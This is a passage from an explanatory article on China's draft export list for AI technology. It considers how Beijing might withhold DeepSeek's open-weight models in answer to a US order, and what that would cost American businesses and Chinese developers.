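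China could still use the list later as it used its rule on recommendation algorithms in the TikTok dispute. Once the list is final, an American company that wants to run a restricted Chinese model on its own servers will need approval from Chinese officials, who could refuse without mentioning DeepSeek. They could also delay an American company's purchase of a Chinese start-up. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator quoted by China Money Network, saw the draft as a sign that the trade truce was fragile and warned that Washington might soon respond with its own restrictions.

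Washington's next steps may prompt Beijing to hold back its own technology. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes American policy as divided between making deals with China and strictly enforcing limits on chips and computing power, and predicts something in between. Stricter enforcement would give Beijing another reason to restrict its technology.

Withholding open-weight models is a poor way to punish one country. DeepSeek can't publish weights for Brazil and keep them from the United States, because anyone who downloads a copy can pass it on. A licence condition could forbid Americans to use the model, but DeepSeek would have little chance of enforcing it against a company that ran the model privately. To deny American companies the next model, Beijing would have to stop DeepSeek from publishing it at all.

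### What withholding models would cost

American users would lose nothing at first, because the draft excludes models that are already public. The small company that sells search software could keep running its copy of R1 in Virginia for private customers.

Companies would lose more as their downloaded models aged. A company that built its product around cheap Chinese models would have to keep an old one, pay an American developer or use the next Chinese model through an online service. The last option would remain legal under the catalogue, but a company like Airbnb, which runs Chinese models on American servers, would then have to send its guests' messages to China, and many companies would refuse to do that. The federal civilian agencies that carry out the US order would lose almost nothing, since Washington has already told them to remove DeepSeek's products. A Chinese measure in response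 to the order would therefore mainly hurt businesses that chose to keep using Chinese AI.

Chinese developers would probably lose more. Free downloads let programmers abroad test their models, adapt them and build products around them. Companies that could no longer count on the next release would have good reason to switch to an American open-weight model. The House chairmen want them to make that switch, so Beijing would be helping to carry out its critics' recommendations. The timing would also be awkward for DeepSeek, which reportedly raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL the same week as its clearance.

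Xi has also tied his reputation to sharing Chinese AI with other countries. At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, he promised that China would promote its open-source models and train thousands of AI practitioners in developing countries, according to *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026). A broad halt to open releases would break that promise to countries that played no part in the American ban.

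Beijing may nonetheless keep its best future models at home. Attackers could use a model that can find and exploit software flaws against Chinese networks, and publishing its weights would also let American developers study how it works. These reasons would apply even if Mullin had not issued his order. If DeepSeek releases its next large model without downloadable weights, the company might also have decided to charge for it, as many American developers do. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) notes that the draft appeared while the two governments were making progress in their talks on AI safety, where both want to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands.
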